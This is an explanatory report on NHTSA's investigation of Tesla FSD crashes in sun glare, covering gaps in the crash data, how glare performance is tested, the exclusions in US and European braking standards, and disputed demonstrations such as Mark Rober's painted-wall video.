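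The 15-second rule also includes crashes that FSD may have done little to cause. A driver who took over ten seconds before a crash might have regained full control and then made an unrelated mistake, so investigators still have to work out the cause of each crash. The rule can also miss relevant crashes, such as one in which a dazzled driver receives control 20 seconds beforehand and never properly recovers her view of the road.

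Another change in the definition could bring more crashes into the investigation. NHTSA's 2024 definition included reduced visibility that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. In 2026, the agency added conditions identified in assessments after a crash. The addition matters when FSD did not detect the glare and the driver did not mention it, because an engineer who later reviews the video may be the first to identify it.

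Records confirming that a system was engaged do not establish what caused a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. Electrek describes a crash in Mesa, Arizona, in which another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla from behind at 3 a.m. Tesla's data also marked driver assistance as engaged in that crash, but an investigator would have to determine both why the Tesla had stopped and why the other driver hit it.

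### What the reports leave out

Under a standing order issued in 2021, NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes involving Level 2 systems so that it can find defects before they cause more injuries (NHTSA, 2021). The reports are useful for finding crashes that deserve a closer look, but much less useful for comparing the safety of different systems.

A maker can report only the crashes it learns about. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, that access to crash data may affect reporting and that reports may be incomplete or unverified. A maker whose cars send detailed data to its servers will probably learn of more crashes than one that relies on hearing from customers or lawyers. Tesla could therefore have more reported crashes than another maker even if its system were no more dangerous.

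The same problem affects any comparison of glare crashes. The nine crashes all involve Teslas because the investigation covers only Tesla, so they are not evidence that other makers' systems avoid this failure. Electrek says an engineering analysis includes comparisons with other manufacturers. Such a comparison would be valuable if NHTSA could obtain equally detailed data from each manufacturer, including cases in which the car warned the driver and no crash followed.

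Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. Nobody outside Tesla can estimate how many crashes are missing. The problem could especially affect crashes involving glare, because someone has to recognise the light as a possible cause and label it.

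Some reports also arrive late. Tesla reported the Arizona crash seven months after it happened. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). These delays make the most recent months look safer than they were, so a new software version could seem safer than it is.

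Outsiders also see less than NHTSA does. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues standing general order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers may claim confidentiality for three parts of a report, including the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a car had the updated degradation detection or whether Tesla considered FSD suited to the conditions.

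Several reports may describe the same crash, and NHTSA warns that it may count such a crash twice when it lacks the information to match them. Adding up the raw reports can therefore overcount some crashes and miss others.

### Crash rates at dawn and dusk

Finding out whether glare makes FSD more dangerous would require the number of crashes in glare and the distance driven in glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024 by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by light condition.

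Suppose FSD covers 100 million miles and has 50 crashes, five of them in glare. If 2 million of those miles were in glare, the rate there would be 2.5 crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.46 elsewhere, and glare would appear to raise the risk more than fivefold. If 10 million of the miles were in glare, the rate would be 0.5 in both conditions, and glare would not appear to raise the risk.

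A count of crashes at dawn and dusk is only a rough substitute for a count of crashes in sun glare. Many cars at those hours are driving away from the sun or under cloud. An excess of crashes could also come from tiredness, heavy commuter traffic, or the dim light before sunrise and after sunset, which causes different problems for a camera than glare does.

Tesla may be better able than NHTSA to estimate the missing figure, which is the number of miles its cars drive facing a low sun, both on FSD and with a human driving. For a representative sample of drives, the company could calculate the sun's position, use camera images to check whether clouds or buildings blocked it, and keep the results.

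A comparison with human driving could make FSD look safer in glare than it is, because drivers might switch it off when the glare becomes severe and drive the harder miles themselves. Comparing the same roads at similar sun angles would help, as would attributing a crash to FSD if it had disengaged only seconds earlier.

### Tesla's position

KQED reported that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive a car by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. This is correct for a Level 2 system under SAE's definitions, but it does not address NHTSA's concern about whether drivers know when they need to intervene. In its 2024 letter, the agency wrote that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for the system.

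Tesla executives also said on an April 2026 earnings call that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues and was still working with NHTSA, according to Claims Journal. If those cars needed new cameras, software such as photon counting had presumably not been enough. The statement does not establish how many cars received new cameras or how well the cameras perform in low sun.

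Some public statements go much further than Tesla's manuals. Replying to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla posted that FSD is not limited to "specific conditions". In its July letter, NHTSA asks whether these statements match the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities, and whether they imply more automation than the car has.

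"Operate" could mean only that FSD remains available, which would be consistent with the manual's warning of degraded performance in direct sun. A driver is more likely to understand it as a promise that the car can handle those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its assessment of how well consumers understand the system's limits, and for any research supporting that assessment.

In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response permanently confidential. It said the material covered FSD's capability in reduced visibility, its assessment of a field incident and an internal analysis of FSD's effectiveness. Tesla cited harm from competitors, as it did again in 2025, and also argued that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear the brand. The risk of bad publicity is a weaker reason than competitive harm to withhold evidence about crashes, and secrecy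 also prevents Tesla from using that evidence to answer its critics.

### Where the case stands

NHTSA has not found that FSD has a safety defect. It uses the term "alleged defect" in its letters, and it can end an engineering analysis by closing the case or seeking a recall. It is not publicly known whether Tesla met the August deadline for its first answers to the July letter. If Tesla does not respond fully, it could face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

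The case was still active in the latest public accounts. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) discussed it after a Tesla struck a patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. That crash happened just before midnight, so the sun played no part. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November, but redacted federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

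According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could last until about September 2027. The lack of an announced outcome by December 2026 therefore does not suggest that NHTSA has cleared FSD or that a recall is near. Tesla has recalled FSD twice before over other behaviour, including rolling slowly through stop signs, and planned to fix both problems with online software updates. Tesla could also handle a recall over glare with a software update if better detection and earlier alerts were enough, but replacing cameras would require work on each car.

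## How is performance in glare tested?

Testers can choose the conditions and count every run, whereas crash reports leave out drives on which nothing went wrong. Testers can use public roads, tracks with dummy targets, artificial suns, and recorded or simulated images, and they can search for conditions in which the system fails. The main US and European braking tests avoid driving towards a low sun, so neither measures performance in that condition.

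### The real sun, on roads and tracks

A drive on a public road tests the whole car in real sunlight and traffic, with whatever film has built up on its windscreen. It can show whether alerts appear and how early. It is a poor way to measure missed obstacles, because testers cannot safely leave a stopped car in the lane. The test driver also has to step in when a collision looks likely, so the test cannot show whether the car would have braked.

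A long road test can still include little glare. AMCI Testing (2026), an automotive research firm, drove more than 1,000 miles on FSD in fair weather. It praised the car's lane positioning and control but called its navigation errors unacceptable. The firm plans to test rain and fog next. It does not mention glare, although a cloudless evening counts as fair weather and may be the worst condition for a camera. If 2% of the miles were driven facing a low sun, the test included about 20 miles of glare, or 20 minutes at 60 mph.

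Driving the same stretch of road twice would give more information. A team could drive it into the sun, then at the same hour under cloud, and compare the distances at which the system detects other vehicles. Traffic would still differ between the two drives.

On a closed track, testers can place a soft dummy car or pedestrian at a known position and let the test car hit it if the system fails. They can measure when the car warned, when it braked and how fast it was going at impact. The sun's position limits how many runs they can do in a day. At latitude 40 degrees on an equinox, the sun takes about 26 minutes to sink from 10 to 5 degrees above the horizon, and its bearing shifts by about 4 degrees. With one run every four minutes, a team would get six or seven runs on a clear evening and need about five such evenings for 30 runs. The track would also have to point towards the sunset.

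### Artificial suns

A lamp stays in place, so engineers can repeat the same glare all day. The sun simulators described earlier test a camera on a bench. Larger facilities test whole cars, and Zhang and colleagues include weather chambers in their survey.

Glare is harder to simulate when the car drives towards a lamp, because the lamp is close. Halving the distance quadruples the light that reaches the camera. The lamp's angle also changes. A lamp mounted 10 metres above the camera appears 5.7 degrees up from 100 metres away and 11.3 degrees up from 50 metres. The sun's brightness and angle don't change noticeably during a short drive. Fixing the lamp to a frame on the car would solve both problems, but the frame might block part of the camera's view. Certad and colleagues had similar trouble with the lamp's position on their Austrian track.

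Lamps are therefore most useful for comparisons. For example, engineers can put the same camera behind a clean windscreen and then a dirty one, or compare two cameras under identical light.

### Recorded and simulated images

Engineers can record the raw camera data from a drive into the sun and feed it to several versions of the software. Every version receives the same pixels, so any difference in detection comes from the software. This is an inexpensive way to check whether an update has improved or worsened detection.

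However, a recording does not change with the software's actions. If a new version would have braked two seconds earlier, the images still show the car approaching at its old speed. Replay is therefore good for testing detection and the timing of the first alert, but weak for testing everything after the car reacts.

A simulator redraws the scene after each steering or braking command, and it can run thousands of drives without endangering anyone. Its results depend on how accurately it models light. If it draws the sun as a bright disc but leaves out the light that scatters in the windscreen and lens, a pale car on a pale road will be much easier to detect than it is outdoors. The sun's position also needs checking, since the simulator test described earlier had the sun below the horizon. A team can check a simulator by reproducing runs already done on a track and comparing the detection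 distances.

### Searching for failures

In an adversarial test, engineers use each result to choose the next run, moving towards conditions in which the car stops with the least room to spare, whereas in an ordinary test they choose all the conditions in advance. If they varied the sun's height and bearing, the car's speed, the brightness of the target and the haze on the windscreen, with ten settings for each, they would have 100,000 combinations to test. At four minutes a run, that would take about nine months of nonstop driving. A search in a simulator might instead start with a few hundred scattered combinations, then try others close to the worst of them. The team would then run the worst cases on a track to confirm them.

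Such a search can find a failure that nobody thought to look for, such as one involving a grey car when the sun is 8 degrees high and slightly to the left. But because the search concentrates on conditions likely to cause failures, it can't show how often drivers would meet them. If 50 of 500 runs fail, that doesn't mean the failure rate on the road is 10%.

Testers also need to decide which conditions to search. They could start with the models and evaluation scenarios for perception disturbances in an annex to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*.

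Security researchers study whether someone could deliberately use light to mislead a car's camera. A successful experiment shows a weakness under the conditions tested, but sunlight may not trigger the same weakness, since an attacker can choose light that rarely occurs in nature. Software that recognises an unreliable image and warns the driver helps against both deliberate attacks and sun glare.

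### What the US braking rule leaves out

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians as well as other vehicles. NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024 and revised it that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It applies to most vehicles built from 1 September 2029, according to the government's online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars star ratings for safety, sets its own test conditions in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026).

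| Condition | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP frontal collision tests |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | More than 2,000 lux, evenly spread, without strong shadows |
| Driving towards or away from the sun | Excluded if the sun is within 25 degrees of the car's axis horizontally and less than 15 degrees high | Excluded in direct sunlight, whatever the sun's height |
| Weather | No rain or snow, and no fog or smoke that affects visibility | Dry, with visibility over 1 km |
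| Overhead signs and bridges | Excluded | Excluded |

Both minimum light levels are low enough to allow testing on a dull day. The US exclusion for the sun is the narrower of the two. A tester may drive straight towards a sun 16 degrees high, which Li and colleagues would count as glare, and the car should in principle still pass. However, the rule doesn't require NHTSA to run that test, and it excludes tests towards a lower sun, which appears closer to the road and the vehicles on it.

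Repeatability is a plausible reason for these exclusions. A regulator that fails a car has to be able to reproduce the failure, and a setting sun makes that difficult. The US rule also bars testers from driving towards a low moon at night.

FMVSS 127 requires the braking system to check continuously for malfunctions, "including performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to light a warning symbol when it detects one. The rule does not specify whether sunlight counts as an obstruction. Testers start with clean sensors and a clean windscreen, so the tests leave out the film that makes glare worse. The rule covers emergency braking, so it doesn't regulate how a system such as FSD returns steering to the driver.

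### Low sun in Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

Euro NCAP has tried to make its tests less predictable. Adriano Palao, who works for the programme, told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to the tests at the expense of real driving. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has awarded points for "robustness layers", which are variations on a standard test, such as a different target speed, roadside clutter or poor light.

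In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe trials with four cars in which small changes sometimes had large effects. For example, traffic cones along the road could greatly weaken a car's response to a pedestrian. Their working draft listed low sun as a variation for most frontal and lane-departure scenarios. They chose variations partly based on whether laboratories could repeat them.

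Euro NCAP's final protocol still includes sun glare, and a carmaker can claim the points by submitting its own driving data. Euro NCAP may ask for a track check of performance in darkness or headlamp glare, but the protocol provides no such option for sun glare. Both glare tests in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) take place at night, with a pedestrian crossing near a stopped car that has its headlamps on.

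*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* notes that evidence for perception layers often comes from public roads, where makers can collect far more data on real glare than a laboratory could. But the makers select and analyse the data themselves, and outsiders cannot repeat the drives.

The pass criterion is also poorly suited to catching the failures NHTSA is investigating. Palao and colleagues accept some loss of performance in difficult conditions as long as the function remains available. A system that stays on but misses the car ahead still counts as available, while one that stops working and tells the driver, as Subaru's EyeSight may do in strong light, does not. However, Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has a section for evidence that the system classifies objects correctly, so assessors can consider more than availability.

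Few points depend on the result. In each scenario,

points for one layer = robustness points ÷ number of layers that apply

The test with a stopped car splits 0.15 robustness points among eight layers, so sun glare, one of those layers, is worth about 0.02 points. Across all eleven car and motorcycle scenarios, a maker that ignored glare would lose only about 0.5 of the 40 points available.

Euro NCAP also tests what happens when something covers a sensor. Its *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025) specifies the material for covering a radar in assisted-driving tests and how to apply it. This test is useful, but a camera in glare may keep producing an image that looks usable, which makes the problem harder to recognise than a covered sensor.

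For 2029 and later, Palao and colleagues want to test across wider ranges of conditions, including changes in light and weather, with more simulation and real-world driving. Programmes elsewhere, including those in China, set their own conditions, so some may test against a low sun despite the US and European exclusions.

### Three Teslas in 2020

*Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020), a study partly funded by the US Department of Transportation, shows how much apparently identical cars can differ. Bauchwitz and Cummings rented three 2018 Model 3s in North Carolina in March 2020. The cars used Autopilot and still had radar. Tesla has since changed both the software and the sensors, so the results are weak evidence of how FSD drives now.

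One person drove all three cars through four tests between noon and 5 p.m. Each car did ten runs of each test. Three synchronised cameras filmed the road, the driver and the screen.

- **Highway.** Autopilot drove at 70 mph along a 5.2-mile stretch of motorway. The driver kept his hands off the wheel until the car asked for them, moved the wheel slightly, then let go again.
- **Lane shift.** On a closed track at 25 mph, Autopilot met a painted lane shift and a row of seven traffic cones, as at roadworks.
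- **Lane departure.** With only cruise control on, at 35 mph, the driver nudged the wheel so that the car drifted out of its lane. Tesla's emergency lane-departure feature should have steered it back.
- **Curve.** Autopilot drove at 35 mph into two sharp bends without lane markings, and the driver ignored every request to take over. This was the test of handover to a distracted driver.

| Result | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
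|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-off periods that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Highway: periods after which Autopilot switched off | 1 of 62 | 1 of 23 | 3 of 64 |
| Lane shift: failed to avoid the cones | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lane shift: no alert | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Lane departure: no alarm and no steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curve: failed to stop safely | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

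Car 2 swerved from side to side on the highway and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. It also headed for the cones in every lane-shift run, so the driver had to steer away. A tester who rented only Car 1 would have reported a much better system than one who rented only Car 2.

The cars' responses also varied from run to run. In the lane-departure test, Car 1 sometimes did nothing, sometimes sounded an alarm and sometimes steered as well. Across all three cars, the feature neither warned nor steered in 14 of 28 valid runs. It steered in about a quarter of them. The study's text gives 21%, based on a slightly different count.

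The curve test is the most relevant to glare because the car had to recognise that it could no longer find its lane. Once it did, in all but one run, the second warning came 10 seconds after the first and the third about 5 seconds later, after which the car switched on its hazard lights and stopped. In the remaining run, Car 2 skipped the second warning.

The start of that sequence was far less predictable. The table shows how far into the bends each car was when the first warning appeared.

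| Distance to first warning | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 53 m | 0 runs | 5 runs | 0 runs |
| 186 to 234 m | 9 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| 378 to 382 m | 1 run | 5 runs | 4 runs |

In ten of the 30 runs, a car drove through unmarked bends for about 24 seconds before warning the driver, although Tesla's documentation specified a warning within 0.4 seconds of losing the lane markings. The highway reminders to hold the wheel were also late, coming after 30 to 33 seconds on average instead of the specified 25.

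Bauchwitz and Cummings also looked for an effect of sunlight. In the curve test, the sky was slightly brighter before the five earliest warnings, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All five warnings came from Car 2, so the effect of the light is hard to separate from the effect of the car. In the lane-departure test, where the cars generally faced the sun, brightness had no detectable effect. The researchers' camera adjusted its exposure automatically, which hid some of the variation in light, and they recommended using light meters in future work.

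Car 2 had a newer driving computer, and the three cars ran different software versions during the study. The text and tables are inconsistent about which version each car had. The study therefore can't explain why Car 2 did so badly, but it does show that model and year were not enough to predict how one of these cars would behave.

### How many runs are enough?

All 30 curve runs ended in a safe stop, which sounds conclusive. Suppose, though, that the system fails on a share p of such runs. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

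p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs, p is 9.5%. A system with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of completing all 30 runs without a failure. A driver who used it in the same situation twice a week would face about ten failures a year.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

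If no test runs fail, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, unless there are very few runs. If one of 30 runs fails, that limit rises from about 10% to about 15%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but the Model 3 results suggest that they often aren't. Car 2 failed to avoid the cones in all ten runs, so the last nine added little to the first. In the extreme case, where each car either always passes or always fails, 30 runs with three cars give only three independent results. Even if all three cars passed, 63% of such cars could still fail. Repeated runs on one evening also aren't independent if they share the same haze and dirty windscreen.

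### What a good glare test would specify

A reader can judge a glare test only if the testers record the conditions that could change the result. The table lists the minimum.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Height and bearing relative to the car, for every run | A few degrees can move the glare on or off the target |
| Light | Meter readings beside the camera, facing forward | Thin cloud can weaken the glare without looking important |
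| Windscreen | Age, scratches and film, with clean and dirty runs | The glass adds its own veil |
| Car | Camera type, driving computer and exact software version | Cars of the same model can behave differently |
| Target | Type, colour, position and whether it is in shade | A dark or shaded target loses contrast sooner |
| Speed | Set speed and actual speed at each event | The same delay covers more road at higher speed |
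| Repeats | Runs per condition, number of cars and all discarded runs | Without these, nobody can calculate the uncertainty |
| Human baseline | When people driving the same runs notice the target and brake | Glare may defeat the driver as well |
| Logs | Times of detection, alert, braking and disengagement | They separate slow recognition from a slow warning |

The volunteers who provide the human baseline should not know which runs contain a target, or they will look for it. Some should drive manually and others should supervise the system, as a Level 2 driver does. Without this baseline, testers could blame the camera for missing a car that almost nobody could have seen, or excuse it for missing one that most people would have spotted easily.

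Outside testers may not have access to the car's own logs, but they can time visible alerts with a camera aimed at the screen and chimes with a microphone. At 25 frames per second, the rate Bauchwitz and Cummings used, the camera's timing error is about 0.04 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.1 metres. Testers can add a lidar to record what was actually on the road. Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance* (2026) specifies cameras, satellite positioning and lidar for recording road drives, and the same equipment would suit a glare test.

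Testing every combination of conditions in real sunlight would be slow. Three sun heights, two windscreen conditions and two targets make 12 combinations, and running each 30 times would take 360 runs, or about 55 clear evenings. It would be more practical to search for the worst combinations in a simulator, compare cameras and windscreens under a lamp, and test only the few most important cases on the track in real sunlight. The testers should also run the same cases with the sun hidden, since a car that also misses the target under cloud has a problem that glare does not explain.

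## Why are the test results disputed?

Few public tests of Tesla's systems record the details that a good glare test needs, so supporters and critics can watch the same video and disagree about what caused the result. Most of the public evidence on glare consists of clips from owners and from Tesla. The two best-known disputes about test methods concern a painted wall and a school bus, not glare, but they help in judging the glare clips because many of the same objections come up.

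### Owners' videos of low sun

Drivers have complained about low sun for years. Voice of the DBA's *No Autopilot in the Tesla* (2022) describes a drive near Denver in low sun when a Model Y owner could not engage Autopilot, while the icon showing that it was available appeared and disappeared. An owner who had used FSD in a Model 3 for more than six years made a similar complaint in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Camera & Weather Problem Is Serious* (2026).

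InsideEVs reported on a clip by the creator Arron in which FSD disengages in low sun and the driver has to take control. According to the site, there was no apparent safety issue. If the driver had enough time, the clip shows the system correctly detecting that its cameras were impaired, unlike in the crashes under investigation, where the alert came too late or not at all. The clip supports a complaint about reliability, but it is not evidence that the car misses obstacles in glare.

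One reply to the clip was "That's HW3 for ya". The car did have Hardware 3, Tesla's older driving computer, so the reply may be right about that car, but it does not explain every report. Pattnaik (2026) reports in *Tesla's 'Annoying' FSD Can't Even Handle A Sunny Day, Ross Gerber Says* that FSD 14.2.2.4 drove Gerber around busy west Los Angeles without trouble, then failed on the way home as he drove into the sun. Gerber's car probably had the newer Hardware 4, because Hardware 3 cars later received a separate build called v14.1 Lite, according to *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026).

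Gerber's account is more informative than his earlier photograph because the same software had just worked well in the same city, which suggests that the sun was the trigger. A dirty windscreen may also have contributed, because a film on the glass makes glare worse. Gerber blames the hardware, because the camera has no sunglasses or visor. He also says that Waymo's cars have no trouble with the sun, but he gives no data.

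Tesla's supporters often blame dirt, and Tesla's manual tells owners to clean the cameras before each drive. But the dirt may be a film on the inside of the glass, where the owner can't easily reach it. One of Tesla's service procedures for cleaning the windscreen and lenses at the front cameras requires the technician to remove a camera cover and the rear-view mirror. In a thread that CYBERUN started on a Cybertruck owners' forum, one member wrote that Tesla used to charge for removing residue given off by the car's interior materials, but now seemed to accept that the residue was its own fault. If so, supporters may be right that the windscreen is dirty, but the dirt may itself be the result of a defect in the car.

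An owner could test this explanation by having both sides of the glass cleaned and then driving the same road at the same hour on the next clear day. Another member, who replied to that post, unintentionally did something similar. After a workshop visit that included the internal cleaning, he got the glare warning every day when the sun was at an angle, and it often ended FSD, which he had not seen before. His report counts against the explanation, although the season or the software could have changed in the meantime, or poor cleaning could have left smears. It also counts against the hardware explanation, because his Cybertruck has Hardware 4.

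These accounts show that a low sun can interrupt Tesla's systems, probably on both generations of hardware, and has done so since at least 2022. They can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody counted the drives without an interruption.

### Musk's images and Tesla's clips

Elon Musk's side-by-side images from May 2026 are the best-known reply to such complaints. The washed-out image in the pair comes from ordinary camera processing, and a person in the driver's seat might have seen more or less than it shows. The images therefore cannot support Tesla North's claim that they show the software can see in light that would leave a human driver completely blind.

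The clear image suggests that the sensor recorded the cars and lane markings. But if FSD's networks work from raw readings, Tesla must have produced the image for human viewers. The image does not show whether the network detected the cars, at what distance it detected them, or what the car did next. To show that the car drove safely, Tesla would need to publish the whole drive with the detections and braking marked.

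Basenor's *FSD Supervised Avoids Deer in Direct Sunlight* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes a clip that Tesla posted on 12 July 2026, in which FSD spots a deer in direct sun and brakes before the driver registers it. The clip is good evidence that FSD can do this, but a single clip chosen by Tesla can't show how often it does.

Tesla's fleet drives so much that clips selected to show good or bad drives give little idea of the failure rate. In one of the posts that NHTSA lists in its July letter, Tesla wrote that its cars cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is about 206 million miles a day. Suppose that 100,000 drives on FSD head into a low sun each day. If the system failed dangerously on one in 1,000 of them, critics could find 100 failures a day. If it failed on half of them, Tesla could still choose from 50,000 successes.

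Critics cite Tesla's patent application for a glare shield as an admission that software has not solved the problem. *Risk of Tesla camera-only self-driving*, a forum thread, gives the application's title as "Cone-Textured Glare Shield for Enhanced Camera Vision". According to ClubAlfa's *The sun is Tesla's newest enemy*, tiny cones on the shield's surface scatter light before it can reflect into the camera. The application shows that Tesla's engineers thought the cameras could be better protected, but it is weaker evidence that current cars are unsafe, since companies also patent improvements to things that already work.

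### Public claims and the owner's manual

Tesla's public statements and its manuals give drivers different impressions of the same system. The table compares some of the statements with the corresponding passages in Tesla's Model S manual, or in its Model 3 manual for the blinded camera. Teslarati reports that Musk made the remark about blinding on an earnings call. The other statements come from NHTSA's letter.

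| Public statement | Owner's manual |
|---|---|
| Musk: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" | Low visibility, including direct sun, "can significantly degrade performance" |
| Tesla: FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" | Snow and fog can also significantly degrade performance |
| Musk, on sun glare: "it does not blind the camera" | The car displays a message if a camera is "obstructed or blinded" |
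| Tesla: FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare" | Rare objects and debris may require the driver to intervene |
| Musk, asked about texting while on FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" | The driver must be fully attentive and ready to act at all times |

Some of these pairs are compatible if the reader takes "can" literally. One successful drive through a snowstorm makes the whiteout statement true, but a claim about safety needs a failure rate, which a single drive can't provide. Tesla posted the statement in reply to a video of such a drive. The driver filmed it from inside the cabin, so it doesn't show what the car's cameras recorded.

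The manual's mention of direct sun also does not show how much performance falls, because a carmaker has legal reasons to list every condition that might cause trouble. But the remarks about blinding and texting are hard to reconcile with any reading of the manual. Until Tesla publishes figures, the manual is the safer guide. If the posts are wrong, a driver who follows them may be looking at a phone when the camera can no longer detect the road, whereas wrongly following the manual means losing some convenience.

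### Mark Rober's painted wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published a video comparing a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus fitted with lidar. The dispute that followed was mainly about a wall painted to look like the road ahead. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that both cars first stopped for a simulated child, but that only the Lexus stopped at the wall, while the Tesla drove straight through it. *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* (Hawkins, 2025) goes through the objections one by one.

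Some viewers claimed that Autopilot had never been on. Rober then released raw footage that showed it engaged a few seconds before the crash but switching off just before impact. Kevin Paffrath, another YouTuber, alleged that Rober had disengaged it, and others thought his hands on the wheel had caused it to disengage. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that Rober replied that it disengaged 17 frames before the wall and that his feet were not touching the pedals. His reply did not address the steering wheel. NHTSA has found similar late disengagements in crash records, so the timing is not a sign of tampering.

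Who or what disengaged Autopilot also makes little difference to the result. At 42 mph (68 km/h), a car covers about 13 metres in the 17 frames before impact if the video runs at 24 frames per second, and less at higher frame rates. Stopping from that speed takes about 22 metres under hard braking (8 metres per second squared), so the car could no longer have stopped before the wall when Autopilot disengaged.

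A better objection concerns when Rober engaged Autopilot. He did so at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in the raw footage, so he made more than one run. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) quotes a critic who says that he also engaged it much closer to the wall in the crash footage. If he did so three seconds before impact, the car had 56 metres, which was enough to stop, but the software had under two seconds to detect the wall. Hawkins finds nothing odd in a YouTuber doing several takes. That is fair for entertainment, but viewers of a test need to know how many runs there were and how each ended.

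Tesla's supporters also objected that Rober should have used FSD, the newer system. Hawkins answered that FSD relies on the same cameras and might have made the same mistake. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, put this to the test within days, using a painted wall with a truck behind it. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports the results:

| | Model Y | Cybertruck |
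|---|---|---|
| Computer | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
| FSD version | 12.5.4.2 | 13 |
| Result in repeated runs | Did not detect the wall; driver braked every time | Displayed the obstacle early and stopped by itself every time |

Both sides were partly right. The older Model Y, using FSD instead of Autopilot, had still not stopped for the painted wall when Paul braked to avoid hitting the truck. It might have reacted at the last moment, though this is unlikely. The newer Cybertruck, which also has no lidar, did stop, so a painted wall does not defeat every camera-only system. The comparison can't show why the Cybertruck did better, because it was a different vehicle with a different computer, cameras and software.

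The lidar company Luminar supplied the Lexus, and Luminar's name appears throughout Rober's video. The company had run its own tests against Teslas before, and it promoted the video on its website before removing the link. Rober thanked Luminar for the use of the car and said he received no compensation, but the company still had an obvious interest in the result. The video also compared a car that people can buy with a supplier's test vehicle.

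There is still good evidence that one Model Y on Autopilot failed to brake for a painted wall and that a car with lidar did brake. This result cannot be applied to sun glare, because the wall gave the camera a clear but misleading image, whereas glare removes part of the image. Software that handles one of these problems may fail at the other.

### The Dawn Project's school bus

The Dawn Project, which campaigns against FSD, ran a demonstration in Austin, Texas, on 12 June 2025 with the protest groups Tesla Takedown and ResistAustin. It tested whether the car would stop for a school bus and a child, and did not involve glare. According to Streetsblog USA (2025), a Tesla accelerated towards 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path. The Dawn Project (2025) says the car was running FSD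 13.2.9 and that in all eight runs it passed the stopped bus and hit the mannequin.

Accounts differ on what the car did at the mannequin. In an April statement, The Dawn Project (2026) says that the software did not brake, disengage or alert the driver in any run. But InsideEVs reports that the car braked to a full stop too late, and CleanTechnica (2025) agrees and adds that it then drove on. The Austin Chronicle describes a pause of a few seconds after each impact. These accounts could all be true if the car began to brake only as it hit the mannequin. A log of the brake commands would settle the question. The answer matters because a car that brakes late needs a different repair from one that doesn't brake at all.

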